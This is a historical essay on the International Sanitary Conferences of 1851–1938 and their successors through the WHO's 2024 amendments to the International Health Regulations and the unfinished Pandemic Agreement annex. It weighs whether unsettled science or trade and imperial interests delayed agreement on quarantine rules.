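# The International Sanitary Conferences (1851–1938) and what they show about slow international agreement on shared risks

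## The conferences, their treaties and the bodies that followed

The International Sanitary Conferences were fourteen meetings at which governments tried to keep cholera, plague and yellow fever from crossing borders without ruining trade. The first opened in Paris in July 1851 and the last met there in October 1938. The early conferences achieved little, and none produced a treaty with lasting effect until 1892. More rules followed, along with permanent offices to administer them. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency that began work in 1948, eventually took over both. Its International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind almost every state, descend from the conferences' treaties.

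### Cholera and the quarantine ports

Quarantine means holding ships, people or goods for a set time before entry, whether or not anyone is ill. Ragusa, a republic on the Adriatic, began isolating seafarers suspected of plague for 30 days in 1377, according to *The Port Health Service* (Richards, 1957), and the forty-day period associated with Venice gave the system its name. Other maritime states copied the idea, but by the nineteenth century procedures differed from country to country and sometimes between ports of the same country. The lazarets, the stations where travellers were held, had by then become a large vested interest.

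Steamships and railways made the delays harder to bear, since a fortnight in a lazaret matters more when the voyage is short. The cholera pandemic that began in 1829 spread into Russia and across Europe, and quarantine failed to stop it. In 1834 P. de Ségur-Dupeyron reported to the French minister of commerce that the Mediterranean countries applied many different rules, which caused needless confusion. Merchants suffered most from this and pressed their governments to take the matter up abroad. Fidler, in *The globalization of public health*, traces the start of health diplomacy partly to their discontent. The French government needed more than fifteen years to bring the other governments to a conference.

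Harsh treatment of ships from infected countries caused a worse problem than cost, because it discouraged honest reporting of disease. Captains had a reason to carry fraudulent bills of health (the papers certifying the state of their last port), and governments had a reason to hide epidemics, since an honest report brought retaliation. Richards mentions both incentives only briefly, but they explain much of what the later treaties contain.

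Physicians, meanwhile, disagreed about what quarantine was supposed to stop. Contagionism is the view that a disease passes, directly or indirectly, from the sick to the healthy, so it makes sense to keep arrivals apart. Supporters of the miasma theory blamed bad air, soil, weather and filth, which make many people ill at once. They thought quarantine delayed ships for nothing and that the remedy was to clean up the town. Britain came to favour a third course, medical inspection, which meant examining arrivals, isolating the sick and letting the rest pass. This is far cheaper for shipowners, but Richards, who did this work as senior port medical officer at Bristol, warned that even the most careful examination will not identify a traveller who is still incubating smallpox.

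### Fourteen meetings

A sanitary convention is a treaty that sets out what states must report about an epidemic and what they may do to ships, goods and travellers. Six conferences passed before such a treaty took lasting effect.

| Year | Place | Disease | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1851 | Paris | Cholera, plague, yellow fever | Draft convention with 137 articles of regulations |
| 1859 | Paris | Cholera, plague, yellow fever | Eight states sign an amended draft; no lasting effect |
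| 1866 | Istanbul | Cholera | Common position on how cholera spreads; no treaty |
| 1874 | Vienna | Cholera | Proposal for a permanent health agency; no treaty |
| 1881 | Washington | Yellow fever | First US participation; no treaty |
| 1885 | Rome | Cholera | No treaty |
| 1892 | Venice | Cholera | First convention to take lasting effect |
| 1893 | Dresden | Cholera | Convention on notification and limits on restrictions |
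| 1894 | Paris | Cholera | Convention |
| 1897 | Venice | Plague | Convention |
| 1903 | Paris | Cholera, plague | One convention merging those of the 1890s |
| 1911–12 | Paris | Cholera, plague, yellow fever | Revised convention |
| 1926 | Paris | The same three, typhus, smallpox | International Maritime Sanitary Convention |
| 1938 | Paris | As in 1926 | Amendments to the 1926 convention |

Twelve states each sent a physician and a diplomat to the 1851 conference. The delegates disagreed over whether quarantine should apply to cholera at all, but they produced a detailed text. They kept the principle of quarantine and tried to make the practice more humane and consistent. Procedure would be uniform, with minimum and maximum periods of detention. Lazarets would be run as hospitals rather than prisons, and ports would charge uniform dues and stop treating them as a source of revenue.

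A treaty binds a state only when its government later ratifies it, and too few governments ratified the 1851 convention for it to become a common rule. The second conference spent five months in 1859 combining the convention and its regulations into a single, slightly amended draft. Austria, France, Great Britain, the Papal States, Portugal, Russia, Sardinia and Spain signed it, while Greece and Turkey abstained, but this version did not become a common rule either. *Adrien Proust*, an article on a physician who represented France at several of the later conferences, describes those from 1859 to 1874 as mainly without substantive results.

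The first effective treaty came in 1892, forty-one years after the first conference. Until then, governments had met about once every seven years without producing a working convention. They then concluded four between 1892 and 1897 and merged them into one in 1903. A useful account of the delay has to explain both the long failure and its rather sudden end.

### What the conventions required

The Venice convention of 1892 covered only traffic through the Suez Canal. *The past and present of pandemic management* recounts that delegates there looked to bacteriological analysis, steam sterilisation and medical inspection as ways to lighten quarantine. The Dresden convention of 1893, which came out of a meeting of nineteen European states, was broader and set the pattern for later agreements. It required a government to notify the others when cholera appeared on its territory, and required the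 others to keep their restrictions within agreed limits.

Neither duty is much use without the other. If every foreign port can shut out a country's ships after a report of ten cases, its government will be tempted to keep quiet. Limiting what those ports may do gives the government less reason to hide cases. In return, the ports get earlier warning, which lets them manage with lighter measures. Fidler (2003), in *Emerging Trends in International Law Concerning Global Infectious Disease Control*, treats these two duties as the core of what he calls the classical regime, and finds the same pair in the WHO's rules a century later.

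The 1903 convention combined the 1890s texts on cholera and plague into one document. More than fifty states attended the thirteenth conference, in 1926, which added typhus and smallpox to the rules, improved the system for notifying epidemics, and set up international control of rats on ships, since rat fleas carry plague. Ships on foreign voyages had to carry a certificate, valid for six months, showing that they had been treated for rats or needed no treatment.

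Aircraft needed their own rules, and governments agreed on them without holding a conference. They signed a convention at The Hague in April 1933, and it came into force in August 1935. About ten countries ratified it.

### The permanent offices

A permanent body was needed to collect notifications between conferences. The Vienna conference of 1874 discussed creating one, but Europe did not get one until 1907, when eleven countries meeting in Rome created the Office international d'hygiène publique (OIHP), based in Paris. The Americas already had a sanitary bureau, which dated from 1902 and later took the name Pan American Sanitary Bureau.

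Borowy (2011), in *International health work*, points out that the founders of the OIHP meant it to distribute information rather than act against disease, unlike the founders of the American bureau. That fits the purpose of the conferences, which in her account was to protect states from external danger rather than to improve anyone's health.

After the First World War the League of Nations also took on health, under a vaguely worded article of its covenant on "matters of international concern". The obvious course was to absorb the OIHP, but neither France nor the United States would put it under League control. The League therefore built its own health organisation, which Fidler dates to 1923. A committee of twelve to twenty experts met once or twice a year to set the programme, and a small staff in Geneva carried it out.

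This body worked quite differently from the conferences and, in one field, much faster. Before the war, laboratories had relied on Paul Ehrlich's institute in Frankfurt for reference samples of medical sera. The war broke that arrangement, and several incompatible units came into use for diphtheria and tetanus. In December 1921 experts from both sides of the war agreed to cooperate on common standards and chose a Danish institute to keep the samples. By 1937 thirty-one countries had officially adopted the League's units, according to the organisation's own report, which Borowy quotes while noting that it had some propaganda value. This was still slow, but sixteen years is well under half of the conferences' forty-one years. The comparison is somewhat generous to the League, because adopting a common unit for a serum does not reduce any port's trade.

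By the late 1930s, three official health bodies were doing overlapping work, alongside the Rockefeller Foundation's health division, which by 1951 was active in more than eighty countries. Fidler says that having so many organizations was one of the things that hampered the effort against infectious disease.

### From ratifying to opting out

Changes in science and shipping made revisions necessary, but each new convention replaced the old one only among the states that ratified it. Every revision left some governments bound by earlier terms or by none. Richards says that ratification was invariably delayed for years and that states sometimes withdrew from points they had agreed. By the end of the Second World War, states followed a patchwork of differing sanitary codes, much as the Mediterranean ports had in 1834.

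Article 21 of the WHO constitution of July 1946 gives the World Health Assembly, in which all member states sit, the power to adopt regulations on quarantine and other measures against the international spread of disease. The regulations come into force for every member after a period of notice, except for a member that rejects them or enters a reservation in time. A government that does nothing is therefore bound, whereas under a treaty it would not be. Richards called the effect automatic, which slightly overstates it because members can still opt out. The rule removed the wait for ratification but kept the right to refuse, which understandably appealed to governments tired of half-ratified conventions.

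The Assembly first used the power on this subject in 1951, a century after the first Paris conference, when it adopted the International Sanitary Regulations. Kamin-Friedman, Davidovitch and colleagues (2025), in *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective*, trace how the regulations changed. The 1951 text covered six diseases: cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus. In 1969 the Assembly renamed it the International Health Regulations. By 1981, after smallpox had been eradicated, the list was down to cholera, plague and yellow fever, the three diseases that had brought the delegates to Paris in 1851.

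The SARS outbreak of 2002–2004 helped end the list-based approach. Since the 2005 revision, states have had to notify the WHO of any event that may amount to a "public health emergency of international concern", whatever its cause. They must also maintain the means to detect and handle such events at home, including laboratories, surveillance and trained staff.

Covid-19 prompted the latest amendments, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 June 2024. They define a "pandemic emergency", require each state to designate a national authority for the Regulations, and set up a financing mechanism for poorer countries and a committee to help with implementation. The committee works by cooperation and has no power to punish. Kamin-Friedman and colleagues expected the changes to take effect 24 months after formal notice, but the WHO brought in the updated rules on 19 September 2025, according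 to Quick News Africa's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025). This was less than sixteen months after the Assembly adopted the amendments, which cover nearly every country.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The companion treaty is moving at closer to the old, slower pace. The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as the first of its kind, on 20 May 2025. It is a traditional treaty that states must ratify individually, and it needs sixty ratifications to enter into force. It cannot open for signature until governments agree on an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The annex would have countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and would give them fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

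The annex is still unfinished. On 2 November, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, was joining the leadership of the negotiations. On 13 November, governments reaffirmed that they meant to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The delay is not due to a lack of broad goodwill. In October the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemic preparedness with only three votes against (Cullinan, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*, 2026), but such a declaration does not oblige anyone to hand over a sample or a vaccine.

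The United States left the WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* that the withdrawal led the WHO to cut its basic budget for 2026–27 by 21 per cent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and to reduce the departments at its headquarters from 76 to 34. China promised an extra $500 million over five years in May 2025, but seventeen months later there was no record of any payment. The opt-out rule solved the problem of governments that never get round to ratifying, but it cannot hold a government that decides to leave.

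### Did the treaties work?

In 1894, a year after the Dresden conference, the German bacteriologist Robert Koch called the cholera treaties superfluous. The proper policy, he said, was for every country "to seize cholera by the throat and stamp it out". He had a point, since a country with clean water has little to fear from an infected ship. But his advice only suits states that can afford waterworks, and until the others can build them, their neighbours still want to know where there is cholera.

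The US Department of State had a different complaint in 1947, that many states had only obsolete conventions to follow or no treaty at all. It was not objecting to the idea of such treaties, and the WHO's new rule addressed the complaint fairly directly.

Fidler reports both objections and adds a more damaging one. He judges that in many Western countries, domestic sanitary and public health reform did more than the treaties to reduce illness and death from infectious disease in the first half of the twentieth century. That seems right, but the conventions had a narrower aim, which was to keep out a few foreign epidemics with tolerable disruption to trade. They had no bearing on diseases already established at home, which caused most deaths from infection. The fair comparison is with what ports would have done without the conventions, which nobody has measured well.

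Rat counts from the port of Bristol are some evidence in the treaties' favour. The port once recovered thousands of rats a year from ships, but by 1957 the figure was usually well below 500. Richards attributes the fall partly to better ship design but mostly to the international rules on rat certificates. His judgement may deserve somewhat less weight because he had spent his career applying those rules, but they did impose a specific duty that an inspector could check, with a measurable result.

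The record on the two central duties is worse. In 1995 the WHO conceded that the IHR had achieved neither of their aims, which were maximum protection against the spread of disease and minimum interference with traffic. States kept imposing excessive restrictions, and most outbreaks fell outside the duty to report because only three diseases were on the list. Between July 1998 and August 2001 the WHO's outbreak network, which drew on unofficial as well as official sources, verified 578 outbreaks of potential international importance in 132 countries. In 2003 Fidler took this as a sign that the old regime might be ending. He also pointed out that trade law had become the better way to challenge an irrational ban on goods, because it had a proper procedure for settling disputes.

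He thought states were unlikely to accept binding minimum standards for domestic disease surveillance in the revision then under way, but they accepted them in 2005. He correctly expected that they would let the WHO issue only recommendations on how to treat an affected country. When Covid-19 came, governments closed their borders to people and trade against the WHO's advice, and Kamin-Friedman and colleagues note that the WHO had no means of compelling them to follow it.

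## The case that unsettled science caused the delay

Norman Howard-Jones, a physician who had headed the WHO's editorial services, wrote a history of what the delegates believed about the diseases. *The scientific background of the International Sanitary Conferences, 1851–1938* appeared in the *WHO Chronicle* in 1974 and as a WHO monograph in 1975. Howard-Jones (1975) argues that ignorance about the diseases caused the delay. In his account, agreement between governments was illusory while they had only competing hypotheses, and it came faster as scientists found the cause of each disease.

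A sanitary convention limits what ports may do to ships. The argument is that delegates cannot set that limit sensibly unless they know how long a traveller can carry the disease before falling ill, and whether a bale of cotton can carry it at all. If half of them think five days' detention is recklessly short and the other half think it pointless, a five-day limit might still pass a vote, but neither half would have much reason to defend it at home.

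The dates fit this explanation reasonably well. Robert Koch identified the cholera bacillus in 1883–84, and the first lasting cholera convention followed in 1892. Alexandre Yersin described the plague bacillus in Hong Kong in 1894, and governments had a plague convention by 1897, before most doctors accepted that rat fleas spread the disease. US army doctors in Havana showed in 1900 that mosquitoes transmit yellow fever, and the revised convention of 1912 covered that disease. Fidler makes the milder claim that the work of Koch and Louis Pasteur encouraged cooperation because germ theory let diplomats write better-informed rules. Howard-Jones has to show more than that, because better rules help little if governments would have refused any rules.

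### Paris, 1851: a vote on the nature of cholera

At the first conference each state's physician and diplomat voted as individuals, so their votes could cancel out, and sometimes did. This arrangement suited an inquiry better than a treaty negotiation. The delegates badly needed an inquiry into cholera, because European physicians had known the disease for barely twenty years.

The Austrian and British delegates held that cholera was "purely epidemic". They took the miasma view, which implied that cholera would break out in a port even if the port detained every ship for a month. Britain's physician delegate, John Sutherland, came from the General Board of Health in London, which had proposed in 1849 to abolish quarantine and clean towns instead.

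A committee concluded, by four votes to three, that nothing useful could be done against cholera. In full session, the majority of delegates disagreed. Their draft convention kept cholera among the diseases subject to quarantine, on lighter terms than plague.

The vote settled the treaty's text but changed nobody's mind about the disease. Delegates who had thought the lazarets useless still thought so after losing, and neither Austria nor Britain ratified. This is roughly what Howard-Jones means by an illusory agreement. But most governments on the winning side did not ratify either (only France, Portugal and Sardinia did), and a dispute about contagion does not obviously explain why they held back from a treaty that had adopted their view.

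None of the delegates mentioned the hypothesis that turned out to be right, which the London physician John Snow had published two years earlier. Snow reasoned that cholera starts in the gut, so the patient has probably swallowed something. He thought this multiplied in the gut, left the body in evacuations, and reached other people on unwashed hands or in drinking water. Snow described two neighbouring courts in London with similar houses. Cholera killed many residents of the court where dirty water from the houses drained into the well, but there was only one death in the other.

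Two courts were not much evidence, so a delegate in 1851 could reasonably have set Snow's pamphlet aside. Better evidence came in 1854, when two companies were piping water down the same streets of south London. One drew its water from a foul stretch of the Thames and the other from above the city. In the first seven weeks of that year's epidemic, Snow counted 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among the first company's customers and 37 among the second's. A scientific committee of the Board of Health reviewed his case in 1855 and saw no reason to accept it.

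The science was "unsettled" in the mid-1850s in the sense that physicians still disagreed, although John Snow already had the right answer about cholera and rather good data for it. He could not show other physicians what was in the water, and he had no way of making them give up their own answers. Filippo Pacini, an anatomist in Florence, saw the organism under his microscope and described it in 1854, but few people noticed, and neither man's work reached the negotiations.

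The French government tried to avoid the doctors' disagreement at the second conference, in 1859, by leaving the physicians out. The text the diplomats produced fared no better than the first conference's. This could support Howard-Jones, because excluding the doctors did not resolve their disagreement, but it is also what one would expect if the doctors had never been the main obstacle.

### What the delegates learned by 1866 and 1874

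Cholera broke out among pilgrims at Mecca in 1865. The survivors carried it to Egypt, and within weeks it had reached ports around the Mediterranean. Physicians could trace its spread from ship to ship, which made it hard to keep blaming the outbreaks on local air.

The delegates who met at Constantinople (now Istanbul) the following year accepted that cholera came from India and that people carried it. They pointed out that no cholera epidemic had ever advanced faster than people could travel, whereas a disease carried by the wind should sometimes have arrived before the steamers. They found no case in which the atmosphere alone had spread cholera over a distance, and so rejected most of what the Austrian and British delegates had argued in Paris.

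They were still wrong about a good deal. They concluded that the disease spread mainly through the air close to the patient and less through water. An official who believed this would air out a ship's cabins but might leave its water tanks alone.

At Vienna in 1874 the delegates reaffirmed that cholera was transmissible and turned to how to control it. They rejected quarantine on land, since nobody could seal a frontier crossed by railways. For arrivals by sea, most preferred medical inspection but others insisted on quarantining everyone, so the conference approved both systems and left each government to choose.

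These two meetings do not fit easily with a simple version of the science explanation. Disagreement about contagion had largely ended by 1866, yet the first working treaty was still 26 years away. Howard-Jones could best reply that port officials can know that people carry a disease and still not know what to do with them. Inspection works if infectious travellers look ill, but quarantine makes more sense if some of them look well, and its proper length depends on the incubation period, which nobody had measured properly. The delegates at Vienna had no test to distinguish healthy passengers from infected ones, so each side could keep recommending its own system with little risk of being proved wrong.

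That reply seems to explain why the delegates at Vienna disagreed, but not why they failed to trade concessions.

 Governments often split the difference on questions that nobody can answer.

### Washington, 1881: the right idea about yellow fever

The fifth conference dealt mainly with yellow fever. In February 1881, Carlos Finlay, a Cuban physician representing Spain's Caribbean colonies, told the meeting that the disease needed an existing case, a susceptible person, and an agent independent of both that carried it between them. He did not name the agent there, but in August he correctly told the academy of sciences in Havana that it was a mosquito.

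If Finlay was right, ports should have controlled the insects instead of detaining passengers and fumigating their luggage. The delegates did not act on the idea, and most physicians ignored it for nearly twenty years.

Those who doubted Finlay's hypothesis that mosquitoes spread yellow fever had some excuse, because his experiments were unconvincing. He let mosquitoes feed on patients and then bite volunteers, but he generally did not wait long enough between the two. A mosquito usually cannot pass on yellow fever until well over a week after it has fed on a patient. The US army doctors who took up his hypothesis in 1900 waited longer, and their volunteers fell ill. After these results, the authorities in Havana attacked the mosquitoes and rid the city of yellow fever within about a year.

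Finlay's case supports Howard-Jones's argument better than Snow's does. His hypothesis was correct and in the conference's own record, but it had no effect until somebody produced an experiment that others could repeat.

### What Koch settled, and what Pettenkofer would not accept

Koch went to Egypt in August 1883 to study a cholera outbreak and followed the disease to Calcutta when the Egyptian epidemic died down. He found the same comma-shaped bacillus in the intestines of people who had died of cholera, but not in people with other illnesses. During a local outbreak, he also found it in a pond that people used for drinking and washing. By February 1884 he was confident that the bacillus caused cholera.

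This meant that officials could now examine a suspected case in a laboratory and knew what disinfection had to kill. Koch also found that the bacillus dies quickly when it dries out, so most dry cargo was harmless. The Dresden convention of 1893 reflected this sort of knowledge. It allowed governments to ban used clothing, bedding and rags from infected places but left most other goods unrestricted.

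Koch had not fully proved that his bacillus caused cholera. He could not give the disease to laboratory animals, and his critics used this against him. He also could not explain by the bacillus alone why an epidemic would devastate one city and spare another with just as many infected visitors. The British government sent two investigators, Edward Klein and Heneage Gibbes, to Calcutta in 1884, and they reported that Koch was wrong. The conference at Rome the next year ended without a treaty.

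Max von Pettenkofer, professor of hygiene at Munich, was the most formidable doubter. He accepted that travellers carried a cholera germ, which he called *x*, but thought it was harmless until it met a second factor, *y*, which depended on the soil, the season and the groundwater level. Together they produced *z*, the poison that made people ill. He therefore thought that ports gained nothing by trying to stop *x*, because trade would always let some through, and that cities should drain their soil instead. He could point to places like Lyon, which had escaped epidemics that struck other French cities.

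In October 1892, Max von Pettenkofer, aged 73, swallowed a culture of Koch's bacillus, having first neutralised his stomach acid so that nobody could say the acid had saved him. He had diarrhoea for some days and recovered, and took this as proof that the bacillus alone does not cause cholera. The experiment was brave but poor, since many people who swallow the bacillus never become seriously ill.

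Hamburg provided better evidence that same autumn. Its residents drank unfiltered water from the Elbe, and cholera killed more than 8,000 people there. Neighbouring Altona took its water from downstream of Hamburg's sewers but filtered it, and had far less cholera. The two cities had much the same soil and climate, so Pettenkofer's *y* could not easily explain the difference.

But governments had signed the first lasting convention in Venice in January 1892, months before Hamburg's epidemic and Pettenkofer's experiment. They did not wait for every eminent sceptic to be persuaded. If settled science made the treaty possible, only the people governments listened to had to agree on the science, which raises the question of how governments chose them.

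### The lesson economists drew

Economists found the story useful because their own governments were failing to coordinate. *Can Nations Agree?* (1989), by Cooper, Eichengreen and colleagues, includes a chapter on public health alongside chapters on the 1978 Bonn economic summit and German macroeconomic policy. Richard Cooper, a Harvard economist, wrote the health chapter and presented its subject as a prologue to macroeconomic cooperation. The general claim is that states cooperate once they agree on which actions will achieve a shared goal, and that sharing the goal is not enough. For example, every government in 1851 wanted to avoid cholera, just as every finance minister in 1978 wanted growth without inflation.

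A government that accepts a common rule takes on visible burdens, such as delayed ships or an unpopular budget, for a benefit that depends on a theory being correct. If its advisers reject the theory, the government will expect little benefit from the rule, but the burdens will be the same. Agreement on the theory can therefore make the rule worth accepting without any change in what governments want.

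In *International policy coordination*, Cooper argues that most economic cooperation succeeds so well that only the people directly involved notice it. His examples include air traffic control, the post, and world public health standards, such as those for inoculations and pharmaceuticals. These suggest that cooperation becomes routine once the technical questions are settled. However, almost everyone benefits from preventing mid-air collisions, while some states stood to lose a good deal from a strict quarantine rule. Shared knowledge may therefore be enough to produce agreement on matters like air safety but fall well short on matters like quarantine.

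The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) offers a version that deals with interests more directly. In *Introduction: epistemic communities and international policy coordination*, he argues that when governments face a complex and uncertain problem, the way experts describe its causes and effects can shape what those governments take their interests to be. He calls networks of such experts epistemic communities. Applied to cholera, this would mean that a government works out whether quarantine is in its interest partly from what its doctors tell it about the disease.

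### Opinions that matched interests

But commercial interests can also influence scientific opinion. The delegates' scientific views often matched the commercial interests of the governments that had appointed them. Britain, the greatest shipping power, was the most obvious example. No one hid the commercial purpose of the meetings, either. Gavi's *Cholera and the inequitable origins of public health diplomacy* recounts that the president of the 1851 conference said an agreement would render "important services to the trade and shipping of the Mediterranean" while also protecting public health.

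A match of this kind proves little by itself. Governments may have picked physicians who already held convenient views, and the physicians may have held them sincerely. There were respectable arguments against contagion in 1851, and a doctor who had watched cholera pass through one cordon after another could conclude that cordons failed without any influence from shipowners.

British India provides more damaging evidence. According to the historian Sheldon Watts, J. M. Cuningham, sanitary commissioner with the government of India, boasted in his annual report to London around the end of the 1860s that he had disciplined medical men and junior officers for saying that human movement spread cholera and that quarantine could therefore block it. The delegates at Constantinople had endorsed the claim about human movement only a few years earlier.

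An outsider counting opinions among medical officers in India would have found less support for contagion than there really was, and might have concluded that the question was still open. In this case, then, a government had partly produced the state of scientific opinion that Howard-Jones treats as the cause of the delay. Haas's mechanism has the same weakness, because experts cannot tell a government where its interests lie if it disciplines them for answers it dislikes.

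Scientific disagreement was real, and some of it had nothing to do with trade. Pettenkofer worked in Bavaria, which had no merchant fleet to protect, and he presumably believed his own theory, since he drank a cholera culture at 73. But Cuningham's subordinates already had a view of cholera that was good enough to act on, and Cuningham did not want to hear it.

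## The case that trade and empire caused the delay

The government of India had good reason to want Cuningham's view of cholera to prevail. If travellers spread the disease, then ships from Bombay and Calcutta were carrying it, and every Mediterranean port could fairly ask to stop them. The rival explanation of the delay is that governments generally acted on interests like these. They could see roughly what they would lose under each proposed rule, and some stood to lose far more than others, so they refused to commit themselves until somebody found terms that the strongest of them could accept. On this view, the doctors really did disagree, but their disagreement also gave diplomats a respectable excuse for refusing.

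### What a government gave up

Governments had long used quarantine for purposes that had little to do with health. In 1821 France stationed troops along the Pyrenees to keep out an epidemic of yellow fever in Barcelona. The troops stayed after the fever had gone, and in 1823 a French army crossed the mountains and restored the Spanish king to absolute power. In the 1830s British merchants complained that Russia was using its quarantine station at the mouth of the Danube to obstruct their trade. In his 2006 article *Disease, diplomacy and international commerce*, the historian Mark Harrison treats quarantine as an instrument of foreign policy as well as a medical precaution. A treaty fixing the length of detention would have made quarantine much less useful for foreign policy.

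Harrison argues that commercial pressure did most to start the reform of quarantine, but that governments would not have sought common rules without the long peace after 1815. This explains why they met, but not why they so often failed to reach an agreement.

Rangel de Almeida's Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *The 1851 International Sanitary Conference and the Construction of an International Sphere* (2012), describes the first negotiations as sovereignty bargains. In such a bargain, a state loosens its control over one thing, such as how long its ports may hold a ship, to get something it wants more. He finds that physicians gradually gained control of the proceedings, but diplomatic agendas determined the outcome. Even the liberal trading states ended up supporting quarantine in the Mediterranean, having managed to limit it severely in practice. He also objects to Howard-Jones's method of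 judging the conferences by the theories that later proved right.

The thesis may help explain why most governments on the winning side in 1851 never ratified. The conference had no precedent, so the delegates made their own rules and had considerable independence from the states they represented. Delegates in that position can easily agree to more than their ministers will accept. Rangel de Almeida declines to judge whether the conference succeeded, so the link between the delegates' independence and the failure to ratify is an inference. This explanation does not depend on anyone's doubts about contagion.

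### Who paid and who was protected

Britain had the most to lose from strict quarantine rules. Its ships linked India to Europe, and by the 1880s they made up about three-quarters of the traffic through the Suez Canal, which had opened in 1869. *Cholera Quarantine and Territorial Sovereignty in the Age of Imperialism* (Howland, 2016) describes Britain, and often France, as opposing quarantine, while the Ottoman Empire, Egypt, the Two Sicilies, Sardinia and Spain supported it.

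Geography explains some of this division. A steamer from Suez took nearly two weeks to reach England but only a few days to reach Italy. Cholera symptoms usually appear within five days, so a port doctor in Southampton could expect to find cases by medical inspection, while one in Naples could not. An honest physician might therefore have recommended inspection in Southampton and quarantine in Naples. Because governments' interests in this dispute were partly medical, a government that followed them was not necessarily putting money before health.

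France wanted fast passage for its own trade and protection for Marseille. It could have both if somebody stopped the disease further east, in Egypt or the Red Sea, where most of the delayed ships would be British.

People further east had less say. When the Sultan issued quarantine regulations in 1838, foreign representatives in Istanbul protested that the dues amounted to an extra tax, which their treaties with him did not allow. He gave way and admitted foreign delegates to the council in charge. The council had eight Ottoman members and delegates from nine European states, according to Ersoy, Gungor and Akpinar's *International Sanitary Conferences from the Ottoman perspective (1851–1938)*. Sixty-three local agencies reported to it, each run jointly by a Muslim administrator and a European physician. Howland notes that Europeans opposed to quarantine still complained that the council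 always voted for it, so the foreign members evidently did not get everything they wanted.

According to Ersoy and colleagues, delegates at the 1866 conference concentrated on keeping cholera out of Europe rather than eliminating it. One proposal was a gigantic quarantine station at the entrance to the Red Sea. *Pandemics and the politics of difference* (Huber, 2020) attributes the location partly to Britain's refusal to allow serious intervention in India. The barrier had to go between India and Europe, which meant Ottoman territory. The Ottoman Empire and Egypt were to pay for most of it.

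Huber also shows that the conferences treated some travellers more strictly than others. Warships were exempt from the rules, and first-class passengers could usually expect to pass without inconvenience. Many Western delegates who disliked quarantine for merchants had no objection to fifteen days of it for pilgrims to Mecca. About 15,000 pilgrims had died of cholera in 1865, and steamships had since shortened the voyages that once gave an outbreak time to end at sea.

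### Washington and Rome

Howland's best evidence that sovereignty caused the delay comes from the Washington conference of 1881. The American hosts wanted a system for certifying the health of ships before they sailed and for regularly exchanging news about epidemics. An American law of 1879 already required ships bound for the United States to get a bill of health from the American consul at their last port. Other governments disliked having foreign officials check ships in their harbours.

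Counting the sick on a ship and telegraphing the number did not require knowing what caused cholera or yellow fever, but the proposals still failed. Howland concludes that the defence of national territory, rather than faulty medical knowledge, explains the failures up to 1892. One conference is limited evidence for a claim about four decades, but this case is unusually clear because better science would have made so little difference.

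Better science was available at the 1885 conference in Rome. Cholera had reached France and Italy the year before and killed thousands of people in Naples, and the Italian government invited the other powers to meet in May. Koch attended as a German delegate, about fifteen months after he had become convinced that his bacillus caused cholera, and argued that drinking water spread the disease. Adrien Proust, the French government's chief sanitary inspector, represented France.

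Ernest Hart, editor of the *British Medical Journal*, had put the British case in a lecture summarised in *Precaution against Cholera* (1885). He argued that quarantine had never kept cholera out of any European country, and that medical inspection at ports was the only reasonable precaution. He contrasted Rome, which had pure water and had escaped the recent epidemic, with Naples, where the supply was polluted. In 1851 Britain's physician had opposed quarantine because he thought cholera was in the air. Hart made the same recommendation in 1885, but pointed to water and drains instead.

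It looks as though Britain chose its policy first and then sought a theory to justify it. But the policy may also have been sound and simply outlasted a bad theory, since Howland himself judges that inspection, disinfection and isolation worked better than quarantine. Britain had not had a major cholera epidemic since 1866, and its delegates could reasonably ask why they should copy countries that had.

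The British did more at Rome than defend their own ports. *Adrien Proust* recounts that they rejected any suggestion that ships might bring cholera from India to Europe, and blocked "theoretical discussions on the aetiology of cholera", meaning its causes. Koch attended, but the conference would not debate his discovery. The physicians went on to discuss practical measures, including controls at Suez, and the British resisted those too. They wanted ships bound directly for Britain to pass through the canal without stopping.

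The other powers had their own motives. Britain had occupied Egypt in 1882, which infuriated France, and now dominated the country through which the canal ran. Huber describes France and Germany, enemies since the war of 1870–71, as united in wanting to "force England to reckon with Europe a little more". The Rome conference adjourned in June, supposedly until the autumn, but never resumed. A separate commission on free navigation of the canal, which met in Paris that spring, also failed.

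Huber goes too far when she writes that Britain prevented all bacteriological research in India. Koch did his decisive work in Calcutta, where the British authorities let him look for the bacillus, but they did not want other governments to base a shipping rule on what he found.

### The Venice bargain of 1892

The next attempt was much narrower and concerned the Suez Canal. In 1891 Austria-Hungary and Britain agreed on a system of surveillance by telegraph, which the conference at Venice took up the following January. A captain would declare his route to the Egyptian quarantine board at Suez, and the ports along that route would know to expect his ship. If he approached a port he had not declared, its government could punish him.

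At Venice the French demanded five days' quarantine in Egypt for any ship with suspected cholera aboard. Proust eventually drafted a compromise that put ships into three classes. Clean ships could sail on at once. Suspect ships had had cholera aboard but no new case for seven days, and infected ships had had a new case within that time. These two classes faced restrictions of different lengths. Britain blocked the draft at first but accepted it after a further meeting in Paris later that year.

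The most valuable provision for shipowners was passage in quarantine, which let a ship go through the canal without waiting if nobody aboard had contact with the shore. Huber explains that the ship had to carry a doctor and a steam stove for disinfecting clothes and bedding. Military patrols watched the banks, and the pilots and guards went to a floating quarantine station after leaving the ship. A ship with cholera aboard might have to stop at Moses' Wells, a station about six miles from Suez with room for fifty passengers.

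Britain thus got most of what it had asked for at Rome. Its ships could continue to British ports, where British doctors would inspect them. The Mediterranean states got advance warning of suspect ships and some assurance that none would arrive at Brindisi unannounced. Neither side had to admit it had been wrong about quarantine. The conference also gave the quarantine board in Egypt formal international standing, so Britain did not control the canal's health rules alone.

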